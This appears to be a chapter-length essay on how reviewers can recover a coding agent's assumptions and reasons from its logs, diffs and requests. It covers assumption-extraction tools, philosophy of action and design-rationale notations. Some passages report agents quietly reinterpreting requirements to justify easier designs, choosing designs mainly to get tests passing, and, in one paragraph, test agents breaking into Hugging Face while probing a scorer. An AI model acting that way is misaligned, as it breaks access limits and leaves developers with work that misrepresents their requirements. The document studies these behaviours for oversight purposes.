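A reviewer can use the records to test whether a proposition is an assumption, but only after thinking of the proposition. The diff shows whether the work relies on it, the request shows whether the user stated it, and the log shows whether the agent looked for evidence.

The log of the invented run lists one search and three files read. When the agent read `search.py`, the whole file went into the model's context, and the log entry would be the same whichever lines the model relied on. Much of what a model assumes has no source in the run. In training, it may have seen hundreds of small programs that keep a count in memory, and it can repeat that pattern without opening a file.

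Looking at which files the agent left unread doesn't help much in finding its assumptions either. The agent never opened the configuration file that sets the number of processes, but it also never opened most of the project's other files. Only someone who already suspects that the number of processes matters will notice that this file is missing from the log.

Even a real check may establish less than the work needs. The search for `@api.get` in line 1 found four files, and the agent went on as if those four made up the whole public API, which the search had not established. Web frameworks commonly use a different marker, such as `@api.post`, for routes that receive data, so the search would have missed any file that had only those routes.

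### AssumptionMiner

*AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) describes a system that gives the developer a list of assumptions along with the generated code. Wu calls a proposition an implicit assumption if it isn't stated in the prompt, the code behaves as if it holds, and some alternative to it would also satisfy the prompt but make the code behave differently. In the main example, the model is prompted to write a login system that checks credentials and returns a session token. Its code scrambles the passwords with MD5, an old and insecure method, and keeps sessions in memory, though neither choice is mentioned in the prompt.

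This definition is wider than the test above, which would class "The code uses MD5" as a decision because it cannot turn out to be false. That decision may still rest on an assumption, such as that nobody will steal the password file. Some of Wu's items do describe the world outside the code. The largest category, 203 of the benchmark's 676 items, concerns what the code expects of its input, for example that a list is never empty.

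The system works in four steps:

1. A model writes code from the prompt.
2. A separate call gives a model the prompt and the finished code. It asks for every design decision that the prompt does not require, with a realistic alternative to each. The model returns records with a description, a category, a reason, the alternatives, a confidence score and a severity.
3. A parser turns the code into a syntax tree, which shows how its parts nest. The system takes keywords from each record and looks for them in the kinds of statement that suit the category. If a match is long, it keeps only the lines with the keyword.
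4. If the developer changes a record, say from MD5 to the stronger bcrypt, a model rewrites only the linked lines, with five lines of context on either side.

The call in step 2 starts from finished code, although Wu presents the list of assumptions as produced during generation rather than extracted afterwards. The evaluation therefore measures how much a reader can recover from the code and the prompt, and the "reason" in each record is that reader's explanation of the choice.

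The benchmark has 180 short Python tasks, 150 from two older benchmarks and 30 new. OpenAI's GPT-4o produced the reference list of 676 assumptions, an average of 3.8 per task. Two developers, one of them Wu, checked the 111 assumptions for the new tasks and removed two. Wu scores each method from 0 to 1 with F1, which combines the share of the reference assumptions that the method finds with the share of its answers that are right.

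| Method | F1, same category | F1, same decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only the comments in the code | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Two open models combined | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o, which also wrote the reference list | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The scores in the middle column are weak evidence because an answer counts as right if it belongs to the same category as an item on the reference list, and four of the six categories each occur in 75 to 86 per cent of the tasks. Those frequencies imply that a program that always named one assumption from each of these four categories, without looking at the code, would score about 0.82, the same as the best open model.

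The right-hand column is more informative because it also requires the description to match. Wu measured the match with an automatic comparison of meaning, which agreed with human judgement on 24 of 30 sample pairs. The best open models reach 0.66 on this measure. Comments in the code were almost useless, which suggests that the generated programs rarely contain explicit statements of their assumptions.

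Linking the assumptions to lines of code was harder. On the 109 items the developers had verified, the system's standard method found roughly the right lines 56.9 per cent of the time, slightly less often than a plain keyword search (60.6 per cent). A version that used a language model to find the lines reached 64.2 per cent. Revising a single decision this way changed less of the code than any alternative, but 16.7 per cent of the revised programs no longer compiled, usually because changing one decision had broken code that belonged to another. All the programs revised by the other methods compiled.

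Two of Wu's sample errors are relevant to the rate limit. In one, the extractor missed the line `users = {}`, which keeps the user records in memory, because nothing in its wording indicates storage. The line `hits = {}` has the same form. In the other, the extractor reported that login tokens expire after an hour, though the code contained no expiry. The benchmark has only eight assumptions about storage and five about security, so its totals are weak evidence about these kinds, which matter most here.

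### Looking for assumptions before the code exists

Singh, Suman and Patidar (2026), in *HiddenLens*, look for assumptions in the written requirement. They define the hidden assumptions of a requirement R as a difference between two sets:

```
A(R) = W(R) minus E(R)
```

For a requirement R, W(R) contains everything a competent software architect would need to take as true, or see satisfied, to implement R correctly. E(R) is the part of W(R) that R states. If a requirement calls for a system to respond "quickly", one reader may take that to mean within two seconds and another may take it to mean instantly.

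HiddenLens uses a small language model to find the words in a requirement that are most open to interpretation, and a larger one to state the assumption behind each and what could fail if that assumption is wrong. It sorts the assumptions into categories such as security and performance, offers an analyst a choice of clarifications, and rewrites the requirement once the analyst confirms one. Singh and colleagues also released 312 requirements in which annotators had marked 847 hidden assumptions. In a human evaluation, 81 per cent of the assumptions HiddenLens reported were correct, and it found 78 per cent of the assumptions present.

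Given the rate-limit request, such a system might well ask how the service identifies "each user". It would have no particular reason to ask about the number of processes, because that number matters only if an agent later decides to count in memory.

An agent can also ask the user. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 tasks based on real freelance jobs from Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The coding agent starts with an incomplete request and asks questions of a second model, which plays the client and has the full requirements. When the agent has finished asking, the researchers copy its context into two runs. In one, the agent builds the software, and in the other, it answers questions about what the client wants. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed all the acceptance tests on 67 of the 100 tasks.

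For two weaker models, the researchers also varied how much the agent could find out.

| Model | No questions | Questions first | Full requirements given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking closed 62.3 per cent of the gap for one model and 51.5 per cent for the other. Some of the gap comes from missing interface details rather than bad assumptions in the ordinary sense. The tests run each program through a fixed interface, and an agent that is not allowed to ask has to guess any details missing from the supplied files. The setting also favours asking, because the agent is instructed to seek clarification and the simulated client knows every answer. In practice, a developer who wants a rate limit, for example, may not know how many processes the operations team runs.

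An agent also won't ask about assumptions it doesn't realise it is making. If it has never considered that two people might share an address, for example, it won't ask whether they do. AssumptionMiner has an advantage here because it starts from choices a model has already made.

### Reading the assumptions off the code

If a separate reader can list assumptions from the prompt and the code, the agent's own account may seem unnecessary. The satisfaction argument supports this view, since anyone who has R and S can look for the premises that connect them. An experienced engineer who sees `hits = {}` in a web service will immediately wonder whether the service runs multiple processes. If she finds that it runs four, she knows that the limit is broken, and the repair is the same whatever the agent believed.

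Wu's results show that such reading works in part, and the figures probably understate how well, because the models date from 2024. But the tasks were also easy to read, with about eleven lines of code each. The Aesop team had the source code of all four packages and still found most of the conflicts only when they put the packages together. Both cases show that the reader has to know, or guess, something about the environment in which the code will run, though neither proves that any assumption is impossible in principle to find by reading.

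A defender of written accounts can point out that the code shows at most what the agent assumed, not whether the agent noticed the assumption or how sure it was. The defender can also argue that the code doesn't show whether the assumption came from the user, but this is only partly right.

Suppose the agent noticed that the limit depends on a single process. If it then opened the configuration file to check, the log has an entry and the proposition is no longer an assumption. If it did not check, the log and the diff may be identical to those of an agent that never thought about processes. The actions therefore normally do not show whether the agent noticed an assumption it left unchecked. Asking the agent to list its assumptions afterwards does not settle this either, because it may find the dependence only then, by rereading its code. A sentence written before the edit would be better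 evidence. It could also show the agent's reasons, for example that it saw the problem and adopted the convenient premise to justify a simpler solution.

The agent's confidence in an assumption also leaves little trace. The program refuses the 101st request whether the agent was almost certain that there would be a single process or thought it no more likely than not. Sometimes the code contains a hint of doubt, such as a setting that lets the company switch to a shared store, but a cautious programmer may add such a setting out of habit. AssumptionMiner's records include a confidence score, but it measures the extractor's confidence that it has found an assumption in the code. An agent that had checked nothing about the servers could tell the reviewer "I am guessing here" so that the reviewer would know where to look first.

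A reviewer can often check the session file to see whether an assumption came from the user. Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026) observe in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* that once code exists, it is hard to tell which assumptions came from the developer. That is true for someone who has only the code, including most people who will maintain it later. A reviewer with the session file can search the user's messages for the words "single server". If the words are there, the user stated the proposition and the agent did not assume it. Otherwise, the agent supplied it or took it from something else in its context, such as a project file with standing instructions.

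The conversation can't show how the agent understood it. In SWE-Clar, the simulated client fully disclosed some requirements that the original request had left out, but the coding models gave wrong answers on 2.8 to 6.4 per cent of them. Working code was not a reliable guide to a model's understanding, because when a model's answer about a requirement was wrong, its software still passed the tests for that requirement in 33.9 to 68.4 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

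## Reasons: why the same actions fit several explanations

In the invented rate-limit run, the agent counted requests in the program's memory instead of in a shared store. Here are three reasons it could have had, each with a change to the situation that would have led it to choose the shared store.

| Reason for counting in memory | Change that would have led to a shared store |
|---|---|
| The agent believed that the service runs as a single process, so a shared store would gain nothing | The request mentions four processes |
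| It wanted to avoid making the project depend on another piece of software | The project already uses a shared store |
| It wanted a test that would pass at once, and a shared store has to be running during the test | The request does not ask for a test |

The agent could run the same search, read the same three files and write the same `limit.py` whichever reason it had. The log and the diff would then be identical.

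The developer would still want to know which reason it was. If the agent had a false belief about the servers, the developer can correct it in one sentence. If the agent was mainly trying to get a test to pass, the developer should look for other places where it chose whatever was easiest to test.

### One action, many descriptions

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's book on intention begins from the ways people explain what they are doing. *Anscombe's Intention*, from the teaching site God and the Good Life, reprints her example of a man sawing a plank. In the same action, he is also sawing oak, sawing one of Smith's planks and making a squeaky noise. He may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is Smith's.

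Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, defines intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense where an answer gives a reason for acting. Someone who replies "I did not know I was doing that" rejects the question. A man who doesn't know that the plank he is sawing is Smith's can give that reply about sawing Smith's plank, but hardly about sawing. His action is therefore intentional under the description "sawing" but not under "sawing Smith's plank".

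The agent's edit also has many true descriptions. It adds a file, limits each address to 100 requests a minute, makes everyone in an office share one allowance, and makes the service lose its counts whenever it restarts. The log entry, `write api/limit.py`, records only the first of these. A reader who knows the code and the company can work out the rest, but neither the log nor the diff shows which ones the agent had in mind.

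In Anscombe's best-known example, a man pumps water from a poisoned source into the cistern of a house where the leaders of a murderous regime live. He moves his arm to work the pump, works the pump to fill the cistern, and fills the cistern to poison the inhabitants. Each step gives his intention in doing the one before. The agent's work has a similar order. The agent creates the table `hits` to count requests, and counts them to refuse the 101st. It might refuse that request to protect the service or to make the test pass, and the code is the same in both cases.

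A person can know about an effect without intending it. Anscombe imagines that the man knows about the poison but says he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. An answer of this kind would not make the poisoning intentional, although she goes on to ask whether people can settle their intentions just by stating them. An agent may likewise have known that a restart clears counts kept in memory without choosing memory for that reason.

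Anscombe thought that a description of what someone is doing is often also a correct description of what they intend. Nobody who reads `limit.py` would doubt that the agent meant to limit requests. But the actions don't show what the limit was for or why the agent chose that way of imposing it.

Anscombe compares a shopper's list with one made by a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. Thompson (1998) explains in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* that if the basket doesn't match their own list, the detective corrects the list, whereas the shopper corrects the basket. An action log is like the detective's list. It is accurate if it matches what the agent did, even if the agent meant to do something else.

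### Having a reason and acting for it

Suppose the agent believed there was only one process, wanted to avoid a new dependency and wanted a quick test. Then it had three reasons for counting in memory, and any one of them may have been enough. Donald Davidson made this problem central to the philosophy of action in his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". In a passage that Speaks (2004) quotes at length in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, Davidson writes that someone may have a good reason to do something and do it, "and yet this reason not be the reason why he did it".

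For Davidson, a reason consists of a favourable attitude towards a kind of action and a belief that one's action is of that kind. A man who switches on a light, not knowing that this also alerts a burglar, wants light and believes that the switch will provide it. He alerts the burglar unintentionally because he has no such attitude and belief about doing so. Davidson argues that the reason a person acts on is the one that causes the action.

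An explanation can therefore be wrong even though everything in it is true. The agent may believe that the service has one process, and that belief may justify counting in memory. But if the agent chose to count in memory only because it wanted a quick test, "because there is one process" is the wrong answer to "Why?". Comparing the answer with the diff would not expose the error, because the diff is equally reasonable for either reason.

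Anscombe's and Davidson's views have different implications for what a more detailed log could contain. Anscombe denies that calling an action intentional refers to an extra feature that the action had at the time. If she is right, a log would have no separate entry for the intention, however detailed it was. Davidson thinks there is a cause to look for, so a record of the right part of the agent's workings might in principle include it.

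Even a record of causes would need interpretation, as another of Davidson's examples shows. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he did not let go intentionally. Similarly, a project note that warns against in-memory counters might make a language model more likely to write one, because the note puts the phrase into the model's context. The note would then help cause the counter without being the model's reason for writing it.

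Both philosophers wrote about people, and whether a language model has intentions in their sense is a separate dispute. Either way, a consideration that would justify a model's choice may not be the one that produced it.

### What behaviour leaves open, even when all of it is known

An agent, unlike an employee, can start the same job again with one detail changed, so the right-hand column of the table of reasons can be used as a list of experiments. For example, if the agent switches to a shared store when the request mentions four processes, the most likely explanation of its original choice is that it believed there was only one process.

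In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed that no number of such experiments is enough by itself. They consider an observer who wants to learn a person's goals and already knows the person's policy, π, which is what the person would do in every possible situation. The observer tries to divide the policy into two parts. A reward function, R, represents what the person wants by assigning a number to each action in each situation. A planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skill, mistakes and biases. A pair (p, R) fits the behaviour if p(R) = π.

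A theorem states that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π when given that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce π.

Suppose there are only two situations, a service with one process and a service with four, and the agent counts in memory in both. At least four pairs fit this behavior.

| What the agent wants | How it chooses |
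|---|---|
| A limit that works, as simply as possible | It treats every service as if it had one process |
| As few dependencies as possible | It picks the option it wants most |
| As many dependencies as possible | It picks the option it wants least |
| Nothing | It always counts in memory |

An agent that wants many dependencies and always does the opposite sounds absurd, but the behaviour doesn't rule it out. The same trick works on any pair that fits. Let −R be the reward function with every preference reversed, and let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as its opposite. The two reversals cancel:

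```
(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π
```

When several explanations fit, people usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description of it. Applying a fitting pair's planner to its reward function gives the policy, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. But the pair in which the agent wants nothing is just the policy plus a few instructions, so it is among the simplest. Reversing a pair also adds only a few instructions, so preferring simpler pairs can't distinguish a goal from its opposite either.

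These results depend on a reasonable choice of programming language, since someone could always invent one in which the true pair has a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a person's goals and errors is far more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify in detail how human judgement goes wrong. This conjecture is open to challenge, because the shortest description of the behaviour might itself consist of the true planner applied to the true goal. The absurd pairs would then be that description with something added, and the true pair would be slightly simpler. But it would be simpler than the reversed pair by little more than a couple of minus signs.

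The theorem applies even to an observer who knows what the agent would do in every situation, whereas a single log covers only one. Every pair that fits gives the same predictions, so the theorem doesn't prevent anyone from predicting the agent. The ambiguity matters to someone who wants to act on the explanation, for example by correcting a false belief or deciding how far to trust the agent with a different job.

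The theorem assumes an observer who has only behaviour to go on and assumes nothing about how rational the agent is, so it does not prove that reasons are unknowable. Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone cannot supply these. People constantly judge one another's motives and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share such assumptions.

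A reviewer who assumes that the agent is competent can rule out the explanation that it always does the opposite of what it wants. If the reviewer also assumes that the agent was trying to do what the developer asked, a mistaken belief about processes becomes the natural explanation. But a reviewer who suspects that the agent cut a corner to get a passing test already doubts that second assumption. Asking the agent also requires an assumption, because its answer is itself behaviour and helps only if the reviewer assumes that such answers are usually true.

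Another way to distinguish between explanations is to look at how the choice was made. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob, who can beat her hand only if he holds a pair of tens. Bob has been playing very confidently, and she calls his bet. Her call fits two opposite goals. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that he is unlikely to hold the tens, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he does hold them. Anyone who could read the procedure in Alice's head would see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, provided that its labels mean what they seem to mean. For a language model, the closest thing to such a procedure that people can read is its reasoning trace, and the same condition applies.

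In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and investigators had to work out why the agents acted as well as what they did. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys. The investigators drew on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted for one another, and on about 1,300 transcripts that contained the agents' raw reasoning as well as their actions.

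### Considering the right option and dropping it

A coding agent sometimes breaks a requirement after thinking of a way to meet it. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, call this specification satisficing, after Herbert Simon's word for taking an option that is good enough. If D is the task description and r is a requirement in it, their definition has three conditions:

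1. The agent considers a choice that meets r, given what D states.
2. It commits to another choice it has considered, which does not meet r given what D states.
3. It accepts that choice, because the choice does meet r given the agent's own premises.

The agent's own premises are what it took from D and any conclusions it drew during the work. The definition builds on Zave and Jackson's satisfaction argument, in which a requirement follows from a specification and some facts about the world. Here the argument succeeds only because the agent added premises that D does not support. Wang and Zhang call these premises the reason and sort them into four types. The examples in the right-hand column apply their types to the rate-limit request for "each user".

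| Type | The agent's reason | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intended reinterpretation | The requirement can mean something else, which the work does meet | "User" can mean "address" |
| Narrowed scope | Some of the situations it covers will not arise | No two users will share an address |
| Lowered standard | A weaker version is good enough | A rough limit will stop most abuse |
| Perceived conflict | It conflicts with another requirement and can give way | Identifying users needs a login, but the API is public |

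All four lead to the same line of code, which counts by address. An agent that never thought of another way to identify a user would write that line too, but it would not be satisficing.

Wang and Zhang's main example comes from DeepSWE, the benchmark of 113 tasks that Yao and colleagues also examined. An agent running on DeepSeek V4 Flash had to change cattrs, a Python library that converts dictionaries into objects with typed fields, by adding a way to keep the fields that convert successfully when others fail. One method, `refine`, takes new data and returns an improved result, "fixing failed fields with new data while preserving structured fields". A structured field is one that has already converted.

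Suppose field `a` has converted, fields `b` and `c` have failed, and the new data contains values for `a` and `b`. The method should repair `b` and leave `a` alone. The agent first considered applying the new data only to the failed fields, which would do this. But `c`, which had no new value, would then lose its original error message. The task did not require keeping this message, but to keep it, the agent decided to merge the new data with all of the original input, which allows the new value of `a` to overwrite the old one.

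The agent noticed the problem before it wrote any code. In its reasoning, it called the merged design "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable", and decided to read the requirement to mean only that the converted fields stay in the result. The finished code failed two of the 69 tests, so the whole task counted as a failure.

The fault is visible when the diff is compared with the requirement, since the code lets new data replace `a`. But the diff doesn't show that the agent had considered a design that would have met the requirement. It would look the same if the agent had never thought of that design. The agent never wrote the rejected design to a file. If it had done so and then replaced it, the action log would have kept both edits, but the diff would still have shown only the final version.

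The three conditions therefore need different evidence. The diff can show that the code breaks the requirement, but not what else the agent considered or why it found its choice acceptable. The remedy depends on those facts. If the agent had misunderstood "preserving", the maintainers could reword the requirement. But this agent understood the phrase well enough to see that its design arguably broke it, so its preference for keeping the error message needed correcting instead. The conflict was avoidable, because in another version of the run the agent wrote code that kept the message, left converted fields alone and passed all 69 tests.

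### Asking the agent as an adviser

The successful version came from SATISFIX, Wang and Zhang's method for revealing such choices. SATISFIX interrupts the agent just before it starts to write code. A message that claims to come from the task's maintainers says that they may revise the description. It asks the agent, as their adviser, to list any requirements it thinks it could handle differently from the description, with its choice and reason for each. The agent is then told, with an apology, that this was a pretence and that the task has not changed. It lists alternatives to each reported choice and plans how to check the choice against the description. It then runs the checks, decides what to keep and finishes the work.

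As an adviser on the cattrs task, the agent reported that its design "violates a strict reading" of the requirement. It cited the ambiguous wording and said that merging was the "simplest implementation". Its earlier reasoning, however, was based on keeping the error message. Any of these reasons could explain the choice, and a reader can't tell which one did, even with all of them written down.

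SATISFIX raised GPT-5.6-Luna's average pass rate on DeepSWE from 44.25 to 50.22 per cent over four runs. Two established techniques in which the agent reviews its own work, Self-Refine and ProgCo, each reached 46.24 per cent, and a third, DeCRIM, brought no improvement. SATISFIX also raised the pass rate of DeepSeek V4 Flash by 3.76 percentage points and that of Qwen3.8-27B by 5.53.

Wang and Zhang removed or replaced parts of the method in turn to find out which ones mattered. They compared one run of each version with GPT-5.6-Luna. For the agent alone and the full method, this was the first of their four runs.

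| Version | Pass rate | Tasks passed, of 113 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 43.4% | 49 |
| Full method | 49.6% | 56 |
| Direct question, without the adviser's role | 43.4% | 49 |
| Adviser's report, without the later checks | 47.8% | 54 |
| Request to review the plan for mistakes | 44.2% | 50 |

Asking the agent directly whether it had concluded that a requirement could be handled differently did not increase the number of tasks passed. Wang and Zhang's explanation is that an agent working as a developer has already accepted its choice and so has nothing to report, while an adviser whose job is to improve the description would find the same choice worth mentioning. This is plausible, but the comparison measures tasks passed, not what the agent reported when asked directly. The difference is also only seven tasks, based on single runs, and repeated runs of the same version in the main experiment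 typically varied by about three tasks around their average.

The adviser's role gives the agent a motive to find something to report, which weakens its reports as evidence about reasons. Wang and Zhang had two other AI agents label the reports independently, and one of the researchers settled the labellers' disagreements. The labellers found 90 reports of satisficing across 61 of the 113 tasks for GPT-5.6-Luna, and 227 across 105 tasks for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The most common type was reinterpretation for GPT-5.6-Luna, with 36 reports, and narrowed scope for DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 95.

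These counts of what agents reported include cases in which the agent was still undecided between a choice that met the requirement and one that did not. Wang and Zhang point out that a report alone doesn't show whether the choice breaks the requirement. They don't give the total number of choices reported, so their figures don't show what share were real cases.

The pass rates suggest, indirectly, that some of the reported choices would have caused failures. On the 61 tasks where GPT-5.6-Luna reported satisficing, the full method passed 55.7 per cent and the agent alone 47.1 per cent. On the other 52 tasks, they passed 42.3 and 40.9 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came on tasks where the agent had reported a choice to reconsider. But the agent alone also had a slightly higher pass rate on those tasks than on the others. It would have failed nearly all of them if every reported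 choice had been a real breach that it went on to commit and that the tests could catch. It may have chosen differently when it worked alone, in separate runs, or the choices it reported as an adviser may often have been harmless.

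## How software engineering has tried to write down the reasons for a design

Software engineers have long had the same problem with each other's code, which shows what they chose but seldom what else they considered or why they chose it. Researchers call this missing information the design rationale, and since the 1970s they have proposed several ways to record it.

### What a finished design leaves out

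Fischer, Lemke and colleagues (1991), in *Making Argumentation Serve Design*, define design rationale as statements of reasoning that "explain, derive, and justify design decisions". *What is Design Rationale?*, from the American university WPI, quotes a fuller definition that adds the alternatives, the trade-offs and the argument that led to the decision. WPI contrasts this account with a "static snapshot of the final product".

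Morris and Paco (1993), in *Towards an Information Model and Mechanisms for Design Rationale Capture and Use*, observe that code and documents often show clearly which alternative the designers chose but may not adequately record the ones they rejected. They wanted designers to record those too, because a new requirement can make a rejected alternative relevant again. Suppose the company in the rate-limit example moves from one server process to four. The shared store is then the better choice, and a note of why the agent rejected it would show the next developer that the objection no longer applies.

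Much of the interest in rationale came from the cost of changing old software. Morris and Paco, two US Navy officers, wrote that the Department of Defense was spending almost ten billion dollars a year on software and that, by many estimates, 70 to 80 per cent of this went on maintenance. Someone who changes a program without knowing the reasons for its design may break a constraint or repeat a mistake that earlier designers had learned from. Fischer and colleagues add that designs often rest on mistaken predictions about how the result will perform in use. If designers record their predictions, others can compare them with what happens.

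Fischer and colleagues thought that no one could or should write down everything about a design. Designers make some decisions while building, without conscious thought, so they have to reconstruct some of their reasons afterwards. Many other decisions are trivial, and recording them all would take too much time away from designing.

The notations below are easiest to compare on a single decision, the agent's choice to count requests in memory. Suppose the agent compared memory with a shared store and chose memory because it believed the service runs as a single process and it wanted to avoid depending on another piece of software.

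### IBIS: issues, positions and arguments

According to Fischer and colleagues, the design theorist Horst Rittel was the first to call for systematic documentation of rationale. He thought that design problems are open-ended and controversial, with no objective criteria for settling disagreements, so he wanted to help people argue well instead of automating their reasoning. In 1970 he and Werner Kunz described the issue-based information system, or IBIS, which is a method and not a computer program. It has four parts:

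1. The designers state a question, called an issue.
2. They list the proposed answers, called positions, including ones that exclude each other.
3. They attach arguments for and against each position.
4. They record which positions they accept and reject. This is the resolution of the issue.

Labelled links such as "more general than" and "replaces" then connect the issue to others on a map. For the counter, the entry might look like this:

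```
Issue       Where should the service keep its request counts?

Position 1  In the program's memory
  for       The project needs no other software
  against   A restart clears the counts
  against   Several processes would each keep their own count

Position 2  In a shared store
  for       All processes use the same count
  against   The project depends on another piece of software

Resolution  Accept position 1, reject position 2
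```

The entry contains a rejected alternative and the argument against it, neither of which appears in the log or the diff. But it lacks the belief that made the choice reasonable. The choice depends heavily on how many processes the service runs, but that question does not count as an issue in IBIS because nobody weighs arguments for and against the answer.

Raymond McCall, one of Fischer's co-authors, identified this weakness in the late 1970s. Organisations including the United Nations, the Commission of the European Communities and the West German parliament had tried IBIS that decade, but none of the systems got beyond the pilot stage. McCall argued that the method had two related gaps. It could not show that the answer to one issue depends on the answer to another, and it ignored questions that people answer without debate.

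His own method, the Procedural Hierarchy of Issues (PHI), treats every design question as an issue. One issue *serves* another if its resolution influences the other's, and it is a *subissue* if the designers had raised the other one first. A PHI map for a kitchen, for example, includes the size of the family, which nobody debates but which affects the layout. For the rate limit, the number of processes becomes a subissue of where to keep the counts:

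```
Where should the service keep its request counts?      In memory
    How many processes does the service run?           One (not checked)
```

The assumption now has its own line, where a reviewer can see and correct it. But PHI helps only with questions that whoever draws the map has thought of.

### QOC: questions, options and criteria

In IBIS, each argument belongs to one position, and a designer can list a drawback of one option without asking whether the other has it too. QOC, which stands for questions, options and criteria, makes the comparison more regular. A question identifies a design problem, the options are possible answers, and the criteria are the standards for comparing them. For the question of where to keep the counts, a plus means that the option meets the criterion:

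| Criterion | Memory | Shared store |
|---|---|---|
| The project needs no other software | + | − |
| The test runs without starting anything else | + | − |
| Counts survive a restart | − | + |
| The limit holds with several processes | − | + |

Each option meets two criteria, so the table alone does not explain the choice. The agent would have to add that a restart does little harm to a one-minute limit, and that the last row doesn't matter because there is only one process. It could also leave out the second row. An agent that chose memory because it wanted a test to pass at once could defend the choice on the other grounds, and the reader would see no sign that a criterion was missing.

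QOC belongs to an approach called Design Space Analysis, in which designers construct the analysis alongside the product, as a second product. The analysis is not meant to record how the design came about, so an option may appear in the table even if nobody thought of it until the code was finished. The table is just as useful to someone who wants to change the design, but the presence of a shared store in it is not evidence that the agent considered one before it wrote `limit.py`. QOC's creators hoped that the analysis would be worth the effort both during the original work and in later redesign, but they presented these benefits as goals they had not yet achieved.

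### DRL: claims about claims

The Decision Representation Language, or DRL, goes furthest in splitting a rationale into parts. Lee (1989), in *Decision Representation Language (DRL) and Its Support Environment*, builds it mainly from goals, alternatives and claims. The decision itself is the top-level goal, in the form "Choose X for Y", and its subgoals describe what a good choice would achieve. Here is part of the counter decision:

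```
Decision problem  Choose a place for the request counts
Goal G1           The limit holds for each address
Goal G2           The project needs no other software
Alternative A1    The program's memory
Alternative A2    A shared store

Claim C1          A1 facilitates G1
Claim C2          A1 facilitates G2
Claim C3          The service runs as a single process
Claim C4          C3 supports C1

Question Q1       How many processes does the service run?
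Claim C5          Q1 influences C1
Procedure P1      Read the server's configuration file
Claim C6          P1 is an answering procedure for Q1
```

Every relation in DRL is itself a claim. C1 links memory to a working limit, and a colleague who doubts the link can attach an objection directly to it. C4 gives the agent's reason for C1, which a colleague can also dispute. They might agree that there is one process but point out that it restarts every few seconds.

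Lee does not distinguish facts from claims, because people have often had to give up what they once took for facts. Each claim has a plausibility, which rises or falls with the claims that support or deny it. When someone adds an alternative, the system links it to every existing goal and marks each link as unevaluated. If the agent had listed the shared store as an alternative and then never compared it with memory, the shared store's links would still be marked as unevaluated.

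Questions and procedures make DRL especially useful for assumptions. DRL can record a claim as the result of a procedure. If the agent had read the configuration file and found one process, it could have recorded C3 as a result of P1, and a reviewer could look for the `read` in the action log. The invented log has no such line, so the reviewer can see that nobody tested C3 and that it is an assumption. The reviewer could not find the claim from the log alone, but the DRL record includes it and shows where the decision depends on it and how to check it.

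Lee also foresaw computer systems that would use the language for their own decisions. When such a system failed, people could examine its records to find out what knowledge it lacked or had not used. That works only if the records contain what actually guided the system. The notation cannot guarantee this, because a model can fill in all the entries above after it has finished the code.

Lee also left open how to combine plausibilities. He thought established methods such as Bayesian probability needed assumptions that rarely hold in practice, such as that competing hypotheses exclude one another, and he was prepared to leave the weighing to people. In *What's in Design Rationale?*, Lee and Lai (1991) later compared notations by which elements of a rationale each makes explicit, and judged DRL the most expressive. DRL was their own language, and they acknowledged that expressiveness is only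 one standard. Another is the effort of writing, and DRL needs a dozen entries to explain part of the reasoning behind the line `hits = {}`.

### The architecture decision record

The format that many developers know today is much simpler. Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011) recommends a short text file for each important decision, stored in the project beside the code. Michael Nygard wrote the article and coined the name "architecture decision record", although, as *Architecture Decision Record* points out, he did not originate the idea of keeping a log of decisions. A record has a title and four further parts. For the counter, it might look like this:

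```
ADR 7: Request counts in memory

Context
The public API needs a limit of 100 requests a minute for each user.
The project does not use a shared store, and adding one would mean
running another piece of software. We have not checked how many
processes the service runs.

Decision
We will keep the request counts in the program's memory.

Status
Proposed

Consequences
The project needs no new software. A restart clears the counts. If the
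service runs more than one process, the limit will not hold.
```

Nygard wanted each record to read like a conversation with a future developer. The context section describes the circumstances in neutral language, and the consequences section includes unwelcome effects as well as good ones. A decision's status remains "proposed" until the project's stakeholders agree to it, which suits decisions that an agent has made on a developer's behalf.

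He was thinking of a newcomer who comes across a puzzling decision and doesn't know the reason for it. The newcomer can accept it blindly, though circumstances may have changed, or reverse it blindly, though it may protect something that nobody has tested yet. The guidance for arc42, a template for documenting software architecture, similarly notes that teams often know about a decision because it is visible in the code, but don't know the reason for it.

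The format has no separate place for rejected alternatives. In the example, the shared store appears in the context, but a writer could follow the format and never mention it. The record would then describe the decision and its circumstances without showing that there had been a choice.

Cognitect's evidence for the format is slight. Its staff had used it on a few projects for about three months, during which six to ten developers joined or left. All of them said they appreciated the context the records gave them. The company was reporting on its own method and had no comparison group.

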